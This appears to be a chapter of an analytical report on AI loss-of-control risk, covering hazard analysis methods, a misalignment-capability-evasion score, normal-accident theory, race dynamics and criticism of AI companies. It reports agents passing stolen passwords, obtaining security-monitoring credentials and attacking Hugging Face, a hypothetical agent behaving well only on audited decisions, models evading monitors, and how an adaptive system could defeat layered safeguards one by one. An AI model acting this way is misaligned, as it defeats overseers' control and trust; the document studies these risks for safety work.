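| Staff stop the run when stopping creates a hazard | The shutdown also switches off monitoring of other tests | The monitor and the test run on the same machines |
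| Staff stop the run at the wrong time | Agents have already passed stolen passwords to others | The alert waits overnight for someone senior |
| The stop lasts for the wrong length of time | Staff restart the test before they have removed the danger | The people who understand the danger don't take part in the decision |

The decision of 27 June 2026, when OpenAI's responders let a test continue despite an alert, belongs to the first kind. Blaming the responders would leave the analysis incomplete, because someone else in their position might well have made the same decision. No rule required them to stop the test, a hacking test is bound to produce suspicious activity, and stopping would have delayed research. The restart on 7 July looks more like ending a stop too soon, because the repairs changed neither the model nor its reasons for coordinating.

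OpenAI's later 30-minute rule for severe alerts makes it less likely that staff will fail to stop a run, but it doesn't specify who may restart one or on what evidence. The analyst has to consider separately that an order to stop can fail to take effect. Anthropic had a related fault when its software kept a run going after the model had tried eight times to give up.

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to catalogue how people might lose control of a system that contains AI. (Steve Barrett, the lead author, is not the Barrett of the fault tree.) It covers the human controller, the AI system, and the channels that carry orders to the system and information back. Some of the failures could occur with any technology. People may decline to switch off a system that their business depends on, or relax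 their precautions after a lucky period without accidents. Other failures depend on the AI itself, which may act faster than people can respond, obey only when that suits its goals, or feed false information to the people watching it.

One hypothetical example is an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to spot bomb threats in private chats. Staff check a sample of its decisions. In one scenario, the agent can predict which decisions they will check and behaves properly only on those, so its measured accuracy is excellent while real threats get through. In another, the agent disobeys because it has found better signs of danger than the words its controllers chose. Staff notice and force it to comply, which makes the system less safe. A rule requiring the AI to always obey would therefore not cover every hazard in the catalogue.

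The study covers only the simple case of people supervising an AI system that is already in operation. It leaves out development, groups of interacting agents and outside attackers, all of which mattered in at least one of the incidents of 2025 and 2026. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues did not compare STPA with other methods, and they leave open whether it would work for an AI far more capable than people. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (Mylius, 2025) found that STPA could identify causes that a less structured analysis might miss. Mylius also reported that no frontier company at the time described in any detail a structured method for finding hazards.

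### Pathways from a hazard to harm

Chains of events are simpler to draw than control structures. Chin, whose model of biological attacks appeared in the section on misuse, divided each of six kinds of catastrophe into a hazard, an event and a consequence. In a sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI (the hazard) creates biological weapons and builds drones (the event), and humans go extinct (the consequence). In a gradual loss of control, AI with general abilities (the hazard) displaces human labour until people lose their autonomy.

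The chains show where someone could intervene. Chin places most protection against a sudden takeover before the dangerous model exists. Early intervention is less practical against gradual loss of control because people want the same general abilities for good reasons, so more of the protection has to come later, in how society uses AI. But Chin gives only one scenario for each kind of catastrophe and no probabilities. The sudden takeover scenario comes from a work of fiction, and the flowchart adds no evidence that it would happen.

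*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) sets a stricter standard of evidence. It describes a chain of steps, each of which it argues needs its own support. The steps are a hazardous process involving AI, real-world effects, wide propagation, failed intervention, catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, failed recovery and a permanent outcome. The paper also distinguishes human extinction from an irreversible collapse of civilisation and a permanent loss of human influence. By this standard, the incidents of 2026 are evidence for the first steps only. Agents caused real effects outside their tests, but people regained control, and the incidents are not direct evidence of whether humanity could recover from a much larger disaster.

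Sienicki and Sienicki call their work a failure-mode analysis, but it differs from the standard engineering technique, in which analysts list the ways each part can fail and score how often each failure occurs and how hard it is to detect. Their chain is a list of claims to prove, with no such scores and no probability of extinction.

More formal risk models put numbers on such chains. Jackson and colleagues describe a method by Murray and others that resembles the toy estimate of biological risk, but replaces each single number with a range:

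1. Choose representative scenarios.
2. Divide each into the frequency of attempts, the chance of success and the harm done.
3. Estimate the risk without AI from historical data.
4. Ask experts how far a model's test scores should change each number.
5. Draw values from the experts' ranges many times and combine them.

The output is a range for expected annual damage. It covers only the scenarios that somebody chose, and the baseline is getting harder to establish because attackers already use AI in ways investigators can't always see.

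Most current models also assume that their numbers are unrelated, which Jackson and colleagues say is rarely justified. Five numbers form 10 pairs that might be related, and ten numbers form 45. Bayesian networks, diagrams of how each event changes the chance of others, can represent these relationships, but an event with ten possible yes-or-no causes needs up to 1,024 probabilities, one for each combination of causes. Standard networks also can't represent feedback loops, such as when an attacker changes tactics in response to a new defence.

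### One score for 13 models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, took a different approach and measured the models' behaviour. Like METR, they looked for a combination of conditions, which they multiplied into a single score:

score = misaligned motive × harmful capability × evasion of monitoring.

They measured these with 29 tasks covering 13 aspects of behaviour, including self-preservation, deception and skill at cyberattacks. They then put 13 models through 400 simulated cases. A case counted as a failure only if the model achieved a harmful objective and a monitor, the older model GPT-4.1, missed it.

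Across the models, the correlation between the score and the average failure rate was 0.84. Squaring this shows that the score accounts for about 71% of the variation between models. For particular models in particular scenarios, the correlation was 0.57, so the score accounts for only 32% of the variation. The score is therefore much better at comparing models overall than at predicting what one model will do in a given situation.

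Thirteen models are a small sample. A standard calculation, which assumes the models are unrelated, gives a 95% confidence interval for the correlation of about 0.54 to 0.95. But five of the models belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. If those five counted as one and the correlation stayed the same, the interval would widen to about 0.40 to 0.97. The sample also includes none of the strongest models of late 2026. Its closed models are GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

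The prediction is also easier than it sounds, because each simulated scenario combined a motive, a capability and a form of evasion from the same list the researchers used for the score. Part of the correlation therefore shows only that two tests of similar behaviour give similar results. Nobody can check the score against real losses of control, since none has happened on the scale the researchers have in mind.

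Multiplying the factors reflects the fact that a catastrophe needs all three, but the product can hide how close a model is to becoming dangerous. On a scale from 0 to 1, a model with 0.8 for motive, 0.8 for capability and 0.1 for evasion scores 0.064, the same as a model with 0.4 for each. If evasion rose by 0.3 in both models, the first model's score would quadruple, while the second's would less than double. A developer therefore needs to see the separate factors, which Huang and colleagues report. For example, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often because it was better at evading the monitor.

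### Rehearsing the day after

None of these methods shows what people will do in an emergency. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an imagined crisis and must decide what to do with incomplete information. The organisers supply the scenario and learn where people disagree, lack information or don't know who is in charge.

*AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Curi, 2026) reports that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies were privately planning for what might follow a catastrophic AI event. They thought the most likely event was a cyberattack that cut off financial services, the internet, or even power and water. Many people in the industry told Axios they expected a major event within six to twelve months. The executives focused mainly on the political reaction, particularly how to educate members of Congress before they wrote new laws.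 OpenAI said that it holds "preparedness exercises" and does not regard the scenarios as inevitable. Anthropic declined to comment.

Preparing for a political backlash does little to prevent the accident. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, describes four runs of a more detailed exercise, in which participants played senior US national security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. This exercise also begins after the safeguards have failed. An exercise designed to find weaknesses in the safeguards might begin with a single ambiguous alert, like the one OpenAI's responders received in June, and give staff half an hour to decide what to do. OpenAI's exercises may include something similar, but the company didn't describe them.

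A few runs can easily miss a serious mistake. If a team would make the mistake in one crisis out of five, four runs have a 41% chance of missing it.

### Whether such accidents are normal

The sociologist Charles Perrow doubted that better planning could prevent every disaster. He developed his theory of normal accidents after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. As Chin summarises it, small failures in a highly complex, tightly coupled system can interact in unforeseen ways and cause a catastrophe, even when the individual parts seem to work as intended. Tight coupling means that each event quickly leads to the next, leaving people little time to intervene. Perrow called these accidents normal because they follow from the system's design, though they may be rare.

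Large groups of AI agents have both of the properties Perrow described: unplanned interactions and failures that spread quickly. Nobody had planned for OpenAI's agents to improvise a message board, and the attack on Hugging Face spread through it within hours. Perrow also warned that safety devices add complexity. A monitoring system needs access to whatever it monitors, and in July 2026 OpenAI's agents obtained credentials for the company's security monitoring.

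Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin, at the University of California, Berkeley, gave a more hopeful answer. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control and nuclear power, where accidents were much rarer than one would expect from such dangerous work. They called these workplaces high-reliability organisations and credited their record to constant training, backups, close attention to small errors and letting whoever knows most make the decision. For example, even a junior sailor can halt operations on a carrier's flight deck.

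A good safety record can't settle the dispute, because Perrow also expected catastrophes to be rare. A system that averages one disaster every 50 years has about an 82% chance of getting through a decade without one. Scott Sagan, a political scientist, later examined the history of US nuclear weapons, which had never caused an accidental nuclear war. He found so many close calls that he thought Perrow's theory explained the record better.

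AI companies could copy some of these habits, such as letting any employee stop a test, but they would find it harder to gain the experience behind them. A carrier's crew launches and lands aircraft thousands of times with equipment that changes slowly, while an AI company replaces its most important component every few months. Perrow's theory suggests changing the system instead, for example by running fewer agents at once, separating their networks, or requiring a pause before each expansion. These measures give people time to act on a fault even if they didn't foresee it. Perrow advised abandoning technologies that could cause a catastrophe and that nobody could make safe enough at a reasonable cost, and he included nuclear power among them.

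### Systems that respond to their safeguards

Unlike the parts of the reactors Perrow studied, an AI agent may be able to learn which safeguards exist and change its behaviour. Barrett and Baum recognised that losing control to a superintelligence would be a new kind of danger, but argued that established methods would still work because the risk consists of events and conditions like any other. Jackson and colleagues are more doubtful because fault trees rely on analysts being able to name most of the possible failures in advance, whereas AI systems work in open-ended settings and may evade safeguards deliberately.

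A system that can learn which safeguard stopped it may get through far sooner than the multiplied probabilities suggest, even if the safeguards share no fault. Four safeguards that each fail 10% of the time are like a lock with four dials of ten digits each. Opening the lock could take 10,000 tries for someone who can only test the whole combination, but at most 40 for someone who can tell when each dial is right. Reinforcement learning can have a similar effect even if the model has no plan, because it strengthens whichever attempts earn a reward.

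The older methods still suit many faults in AI development. For example, the coding error that exposed Claude's reasoning to its reward program and the internet connection left open in Anthropic's tests didn't adapt to anyone's checks, so an analyst could put either in a fault tree and estimate how often such mistakes occur.

The case for using STPA on behaviour that adapts is stronger, because engineers have long applied it to systems that include people. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues point out that people can also deceive their overseers, and that a chief executive manages to control an organisation with far more knowledge than any one person has. They accept that AI may differ greatly from people in its speed and in the scale on which it can deceive. But STPA only identifies the possibility that a model will deceive its monitors. To learn how often a monitor would fail against a determined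 opponent, a company needs to test it against one.

In a test of monitors at Anthropic, a METR researcher played the attacker by posing as an evil Claude. The result of such a test depends on who plays the attacker. If the model is better than the person at evading the monitors, they will fail more often in use than they did in the test, and the failure rate in the fault tree will be too low.

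## Whether one developer's caution lowers the total risk

A company could test its monitors against skilled attackers, fix every weakness the attackers found and still not make the world much safer. Other companies are building similar models, and a catastrophe could come from any of them or from the pressure they put on one another. How much one developer's caution helps therefore depends on how governments and other developers respond.

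### Catastrophe without a reckless decision

In early 2025 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a scenario he called "catastrophe through chaos". In it, AI learns to do most research work, and between six months and three years later it far surpasses people. At least three companies are within six months of one another in AI development, and new methods spread quickly because researchers change jobs and details leak. He took the scenario's dates from *What's the short timeline plan?*, where he had called it plausible that AI could replace a top researcher at a leading company by 2027.

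The safeguards in this scenario work fairly well. Agents sometimes deceive people or try to switch off their guardrails, and accidents cost money and some lives, but each model clearly does more good than harm, so it is easy to defend releasing the next one. Then all the problems get worse at once. Armies come to see AI as a strategic weapon, governments have no plan for taking charge of it, and companies need investors to pay for the next round of computers.

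Hobbhahn doesn't specify what finally goes wrong, because he thinks such a brittle situation could fail in many places. Afterwards, when nobody can undo the damage, everyone blames someone else. One leader says a rival country was racing, and another says the military would not have allowed a halt. Hobbhahn calls this his median scenario for a catastrophe, not for AI development as a whole.

Risks that are small enough to defend one at a time can add up. Suppose five companies release six models each, and every release has an independent 1% chance of causing an irreversible disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is

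1 − 0.99^30 ≈ 26%.

In this example, if one company removed all the risk from its own releases and the other four carried on as before, the total risk would fall only to about 21%. The company could achieve the same reduction by giving away safety methods that cut the risk of every company's releases by a fifth.

Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, expects AI to turn out well. If it doesn't, he thinks the most likely bad outcome is a "hot mess", his term for a combination of many problems with no single cause. He compares it to the First World War. None of the countries intended a four-year global conflict, but the situation was already unstable when the trigger came.

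In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and public anger slows the construction of data centres. Computing power becomes scarce, so companies reserve it for their richest customers. Terrorists then use AI in a serious attack, and the US government panics and restricts all new models to national security work and the companies' own research. China stops publishing its models and begins a secret programme. Eventually one side thinks it has a large but temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

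Hobbhahn's scenario depends on AI quickly surpassing people, while Barak's could happen with models that mostly follow instructions. In either case, a company's tests might find nothing wrong. In Barak's scenario, restrictions meant as a safety measure make matters worse by hiding the most capable models from the public and from rival governments. The real US restrictions on Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 lasted less than three weeks, and Chinese companies were still publishing open-weight models in November.

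### What a small lead allows

A company that is ahead of its rivals can use some of its lead for safety. Suppose the nearest rival is three months behind. If the leader stops, the rival catches up in three months. If the leader works at half speed, the rival needs six months, but the leader still gives up three months of progress. The lead therefore allows three months of delay in total, however the company spreads it out. If AI doubled the speed of everyone's research, the same lead would allow only six weeks.

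In *Ten people on the inside*, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research describes how much care different companies might take. The most careful company would follow a full safety case, aiming for less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% even if the model tried fairly hard to defeat the safeguards. Meeting the second target would also meet the first if the chance that the model tries is below about 20%. Shlegeris doubts that companies facing competition will be able to meet such standards.

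He thinks a company is more likely to be a "rushed reasonable developer", whose leaders take the danger seriously but are in too much of a hurry to install protections carefully or err on the side of caution. Such a company may knowingly accept a risk. An outsider would find it hard to tell this company from one that uses competition as an excuse, since both would release the model.

Most of Shlegeris's essay concerns a worse case, in which a company doesn't take misalignment seriously but employs ten people who do. In his scenario, they have about 3% of the company's computing power and no authority to make anyone else's work harder. He thinks they could still substantially reduce the risk by gathering evidence of danger and installing protections that require few resources. In the discussion under the essay, one sceptic doubted that useful measures could leave everyone else's work undisturbed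 and thought 0.3% of the computing power more realistic, but conceded that the group might manage to monitor internal agents after they had acted. OpenAI lacked monitors of that kind on its July 2026 evaluations, so even this modest measure could matter.

Shlegeris also suggests that a responsible company that falls behind an irresponsible leader should perhaps prioritise research the leader could adopt over reducing the risks from its own models. This is consistent with the example of the five companies. The approach works only if the leader is willing to use the research, so Shlegeris emphasises protections that need few resources and little cooperation.

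In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt, who developed many of these ideas with Shlegeris, set out Plans A, B, C and D for misalignment risk, ordered from the most political will for safety to the least. Plan C is for a leading company that has to rely on its own limited lead. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* argues that such a company should probably accept some risk of losing control at first, to save more time for the handoff, a later and more important step when people start relying on AI to carry on the work.

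Suppose the risk is 2% at the first stage and 20% at the handoff, the company has three months to spend, and each month halves the risk at the stage where it is spent.

| How the company spends three months | First-stage risk | Handoff risk | Approximate total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the first stage | 0.25% | 20% | 20% |
| One month on the first stage, two on the handoff | 1% | 5% | 6% |
| All on the handoff | 2% | 2.5% | 4.5% |

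The safest plan does not reduce the first risk, so people who saw only the first stage might reasonably call a company following it careless. But a careless company could use the same reasoning to postpone its precautions, then find another reason to delay them at the handoff. To make the plan credible, a company could announce in advance what would make it stop and let outsiders check whether it had stopped.

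### The argument that safety measures make disaster worse

Saving precautions for later assumes that precautions help. In *AI Safety*, the philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne question this assumption. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so giving it to her could mean that she dies instead of breaking a few bones.

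They then apply the same reasoning to AI, with four premises:

- A safety failure will occur, which they define as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths.
- The more powerful AI is expected to be when it first fails, the worse the expected result.
- Safety measures raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
- People shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse.

It follows that people shouldn't provide the safety measures. Cappelen and his colleagues offer this as a puzzle, in which reasoning that seems sound leads to a conclusion most people find hard to believe. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to decide which premise is false.

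The difference in harm can be so large that even a very effective safety measure looks bad. Suppose that an early failure is certain without the measure and would kill a million people. With the measure, the early failure doesn't happen, but a later one could kill a billion. If *p* is the chance of the later failure, the measure reduces expected deaths only when

*p* × 1,000,000,000 < 1,000,000,

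which means that *p* must be below 0.1%. A measure that left a 1% chance of the later failure would prevent disaster 99 times out of 100, yet it would raise expected deaths from one million to ten million.

This calculation implicitly assumes that the early disaster would prevent the later one. If companies kept building more powerful AI afterwards, the world would suffer the first disaster and still face the second. Cappelen and colleagues illustrate this with a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack 15 times as deadly but lowers total deaths from 432,000 to 430,000.

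The original argument works only if people learn from the early disaster. With the same numbers, lowering the chance of the later disaster by more than 0.1 percentage points would outweigh the early disaster's million deaths. That is a small reduction, and a real catastrophe might well cause a larger one, but it might also make the later disaster more likely if frightened governments started a secret race like the one Barak imagines. People can also learn from failures that kill nobody. OpenAI changed its rules after the attack on Hugging Face, which caused no known injuries.

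### Whether failure is unavoidable

Cappelen and his colleagues consider three kinds of reply. Optimists think safety can improve faster than the danger grows. Holists accept that the first failure will be worse but look at the total effect, including lessons learned and the benefits of AI. Mitigators accept that AI will fail and try to limit the damage.

Cappelen and colleagues raise three problems for the optimists. First, every protection depends on fallible people and devices, which limits its reliability. Second, each step towards perfection is harder than the last, just as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye. Third, even if safety usually keeps pace with danger, it will sometimes fall briefly behind, and the later this happens, the more powerful the AI will be.

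They raise similar objections to mitigation. A measure that sometimes delays failure and sometimes brings it forward can do harm even if it leaves the average date unchanged. Suppose the damage equals the square of the number of years before failure. A failure in year 5 does 25 units of damage. If the failure is equally likely in year 2 or year 8, the expected damage is 34 units, because the late failure adds more damage than the early one avoids. They accept that some measures both prevent a fall and soften it. For example, handles fixed to the rock would make the climb easier and give a falling climber something to grab.

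The first premise is the hardest to defend. If the chance of failure stayed at 1% a year, there would be a 63% chance of a failure in the first century, and a failure would eventually become almost certain. But if the chance began at 10% and halved every year, there would be about an 81% chance that no failure ever happened. Failure is therefore unavoidable only if the yearly risk doesn't keep falling fast enough.

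Recent evidence is mixed. In one of Anthropic's sandbox tests, misbehaviour fell about twelvefold between Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, much faster than halving each year. Over a similar period, the UK AI Security Institute found that models were becoming harder to monitor. Neither result measures the chance of an event that kills 10,000 people. The bullseye comparison is a reason to expect slower progress later, but it doesn't measure how much slower.

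Chalk is dangerous to the climber because she keeps climbing, but she could also come down. Similarly, the argument counts only against safety measures that help companies keep building more powerful AI, not against stopping. Cappelen and colleagues themselves suggest that people who accept the argument might favour a ban on some AI research or restrictions on hardware.

They also concede that nobody can be sure of an AI Armageddon, since a superintelligence might ignore people the way people ignore ants. Their argument can still hold, because it only requires the expected harm to rise with the AI's power. But the concession makes the billion deaths in the calculation less certain. If AI became able to kill everyone, a later failure could not kill more people than an earlier one, though Cappelen and his colleagues note that some outcomes might be worse than death.

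The premise about safety measures has a more familiar basis. A company that seems safe may attract more money, which lets it build powerful AI sooner. Critics accuse Anthropic of profiting from its safety reputation in this way.

### The case for staying at the frontier

Researchers who left OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021, saying that they wanted to put safety first. They would have built less powerful AI if they had stayed out of the race. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares (So8res, 2026) writes that the leaders of AI companies defend taking part on the grounds that they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors.

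Barak, who works at OpenAI but was giving his own opinions, also argues on Windows on Theory that releasing strong models widely lets millions of people find their faults, while models that only companies and armies use can fail without anyone outside noticing. He thinks monitored access can deter misuse better than refusals alone. A foreign intelligence officer may as well try if the only risk is a refusal, but may hold back if trying could expose a whole operation. These arguments support releasing a model with good monitoring more strongly than they support building the next one quickly.

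The argument for racing more safely depends on how likely the careful company is to reach the most dangerous kind of AI first. If that chance is *q*, the total risk is

*q* × (risk if the careful company is first) + (1 − *q*) × (risk if another company is first).

The table uses invented numbers, with *q* at 30%.

| Assumption | Risk if the careful company is first | Risk if another is first | Total if it stays | Total if it leaves |
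|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care halves the risk | 10% | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Care halves the risk, but extra competition adds 5 points to everyone's risk | 15% | 25% | 22% | 20% |
| No company can succeed with present methods | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% | Near 100% |

In the first row, the company lowers the total risk by staying, but only by three percentage points. That benefit disappears if its presence makes everyone else hurry enough to add three points to the risk. A successful safety company hires talented researchers, shows investors what is possible and gives its competitors someone to catch. It may also publish safety methods that competitors adopt. Nobody has measured these effects well enough to say whether they add up to more or less than three points.

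The last row is roughly the view of Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that no team could build a superintelligence with anything like present methods and keep it from destroying humanity. In their story, even Galvanic, a fairly careful developer, fails. If they are right, it doesn't matter who finishes first, and caution helps only if it delays or prevents the attempt. They rely on argument because no experiment can yet test what a superintelligence would do. But successes in training today's models don't refute their claim, since it is about far more capable systems.

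In his November 2026 essay, Soares is less absolute about the ethics. He is not sure whether it is moral to build such a technology because one could do it more safely than somebody else. But he insists that anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make it necessary. Outsiders can check whether Anthropic is trying to end the race, even though they can't observe what would have happened without the company.

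In June 2026, Anthropic called for an option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI's representatives told reporters they had talked with Anthropic, Google and other companies about pausing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both released stronger models since then.

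### Whether today's companies are careful

Jacob Coxon resigned on 8 September 2026 and left the industry after three years of training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that Coxon thought their safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, but didn't call it fake. Coxon thought their researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they expected a competitor to move faster if they stopped. He also argued that private companies shouldn't make this decision alone.

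Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. According to Stanciuc, Hubinger believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". His figure is a personal judgement, and his statement about the plan is stronger evidence because he is well placed to know whether his company has one.

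Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also accepted much of the criticism. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) quotes him as saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". He then published a plan to keep building. Soares (So8res) is more critical of Amodei's response. By his account, the journalist Anderson Cooper asked Amodei in a television interview that month whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill everyone. Amodei turned to Coxon's resignation and insisted that Coxon's concerns were not mainly about Anthropic. Coxon disavowed that claim almost immediately.

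Coxon and Hubinger both think that the danger is real and that the work is not on track. They differ on whether a person who believes this should stay and help the company do better, or leave.

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, thinks that employees who prioritize safety should leave frontier AI companies. In a September speech to the UN Security Council (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*), he complained that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, offer no convincing technical solutions and say that they are locked in a race. On 8 October he appealed directly to the companies' employees in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He described how he had once played down his colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the possibility that his life's work might do harm. He called this motivated reasoning,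 and it could affect anyone whose career depends on believing that their company makes things safer.

But people with biased reasons can still be right. If only ten people at a company work on misalignment, losing them could do serious harm. One participant in the discussion under *Ten people on the inside* usually advises safety researchers not to leave a company that has very few of them, but thought this didn't apply to Anthropic, where many others would do the work. Bengio's advice is thus easier to defend the more safety staff a company has. It would also affect the race more if people who make models more capable left too, as Coxon did.

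On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety organised *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories declare that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". They accuse it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety reputation to attract investors and employees. Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports the organisers' more specific charges that Anthropic presented self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its own commitments to pause, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

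*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), a newsletter from the organisation behind the statement, reports that more than 1,000 people signed within a week. The signatories include the Turing Award winner Judea Pearl, Soares, and Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face. Some campaign for a pause in AI development, while others want AI built as fast as possible. This range of views is good evidence that distrust of Anthropic extends beyond one faction. But the signatories would give opposite answers about what the company should do instead, so their support for the statement is poor evidence on that question.

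The statement is also weak evidence about whether Anthropic lowers the total risk, because a company could exaggerate its safety and still be safer than whoever would replace it. The charge about money is more relevant. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that the share sale raised more than $81 billion. If investors invested even a tenth of that because they thought Anthropic was safe, its reputation brought in more than $8 billion, some of which could pay for the more powerful AI it warns about. Cappelen and his colleagues describe this mechanism, though nobody knows how investors would have behaved if Anthropic had a worse reputation.

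The companies had answered similar criticism in September. In an Associated Press report published by ABC News, an Anthropic spokesperson noted that the company had called for regulation for several years. OpenAI's spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, pointed to its recent pause in training its most advanced models, and said that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". The pause is better evidence of care than the call for regulation, because OpenAI gave up research time for it. But it followed an incident that OpenAI had failed to stop, so it shows more willingness to react to problems than to act before they occur.

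Other critics think the whole debate concerns the wrong dangers. Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, told the Associated Press that talk of human extinction draws attention away from harms such as the military use of AI. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute makes a similar complaint about Anthropic in the institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*. She thinks Anthropic has focused too much on future catastrophes since its first safety policy, and too little on everyday chatbot errors. A company that satisfied Shoker and Khlaaf might do nothing about the risks that worry Coxon, and vice versa.

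### Pausing together

If companies keep racing because each expects the others to continue, a joint pause would remove that reason to race. Barak writes on Windows on Theory that the strongest argument for a pause is that it would give safety research time to catch up. He is less sure that societies would use the time well. Governments reacted to COVID-19 within weeks but have responded slowly to climate change, and he thinks the dangers of AI may look more like climate change until it is too late.

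The effect of a pause would depend on its terms. If companies stopped training new models but went on selling existing ones, they might compete harder for customers before the pause ended. If the rules allowed research up to some level of capability, everyone could race to that level. Inspectors would also struggle to tell safety research from work that makes models more powerful, and a company might disguise training as ordinary use of a model. Barak adds that a pause could protect today's leaders from new competitors, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty favoured countries that already had the bomb. He still thinks governments should consider a pause that inspectors can verify.

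The companies can't rely on the US government to arrange a pause soon. ABC News reported in September that President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China. OpenAI's representatives argue that independent auditors should check the companies' progress if the government won't regulate them. To verify a pause, those auditors would need access to training records that a company might prefer to hide, and the right to publish their findings without the company's permission.
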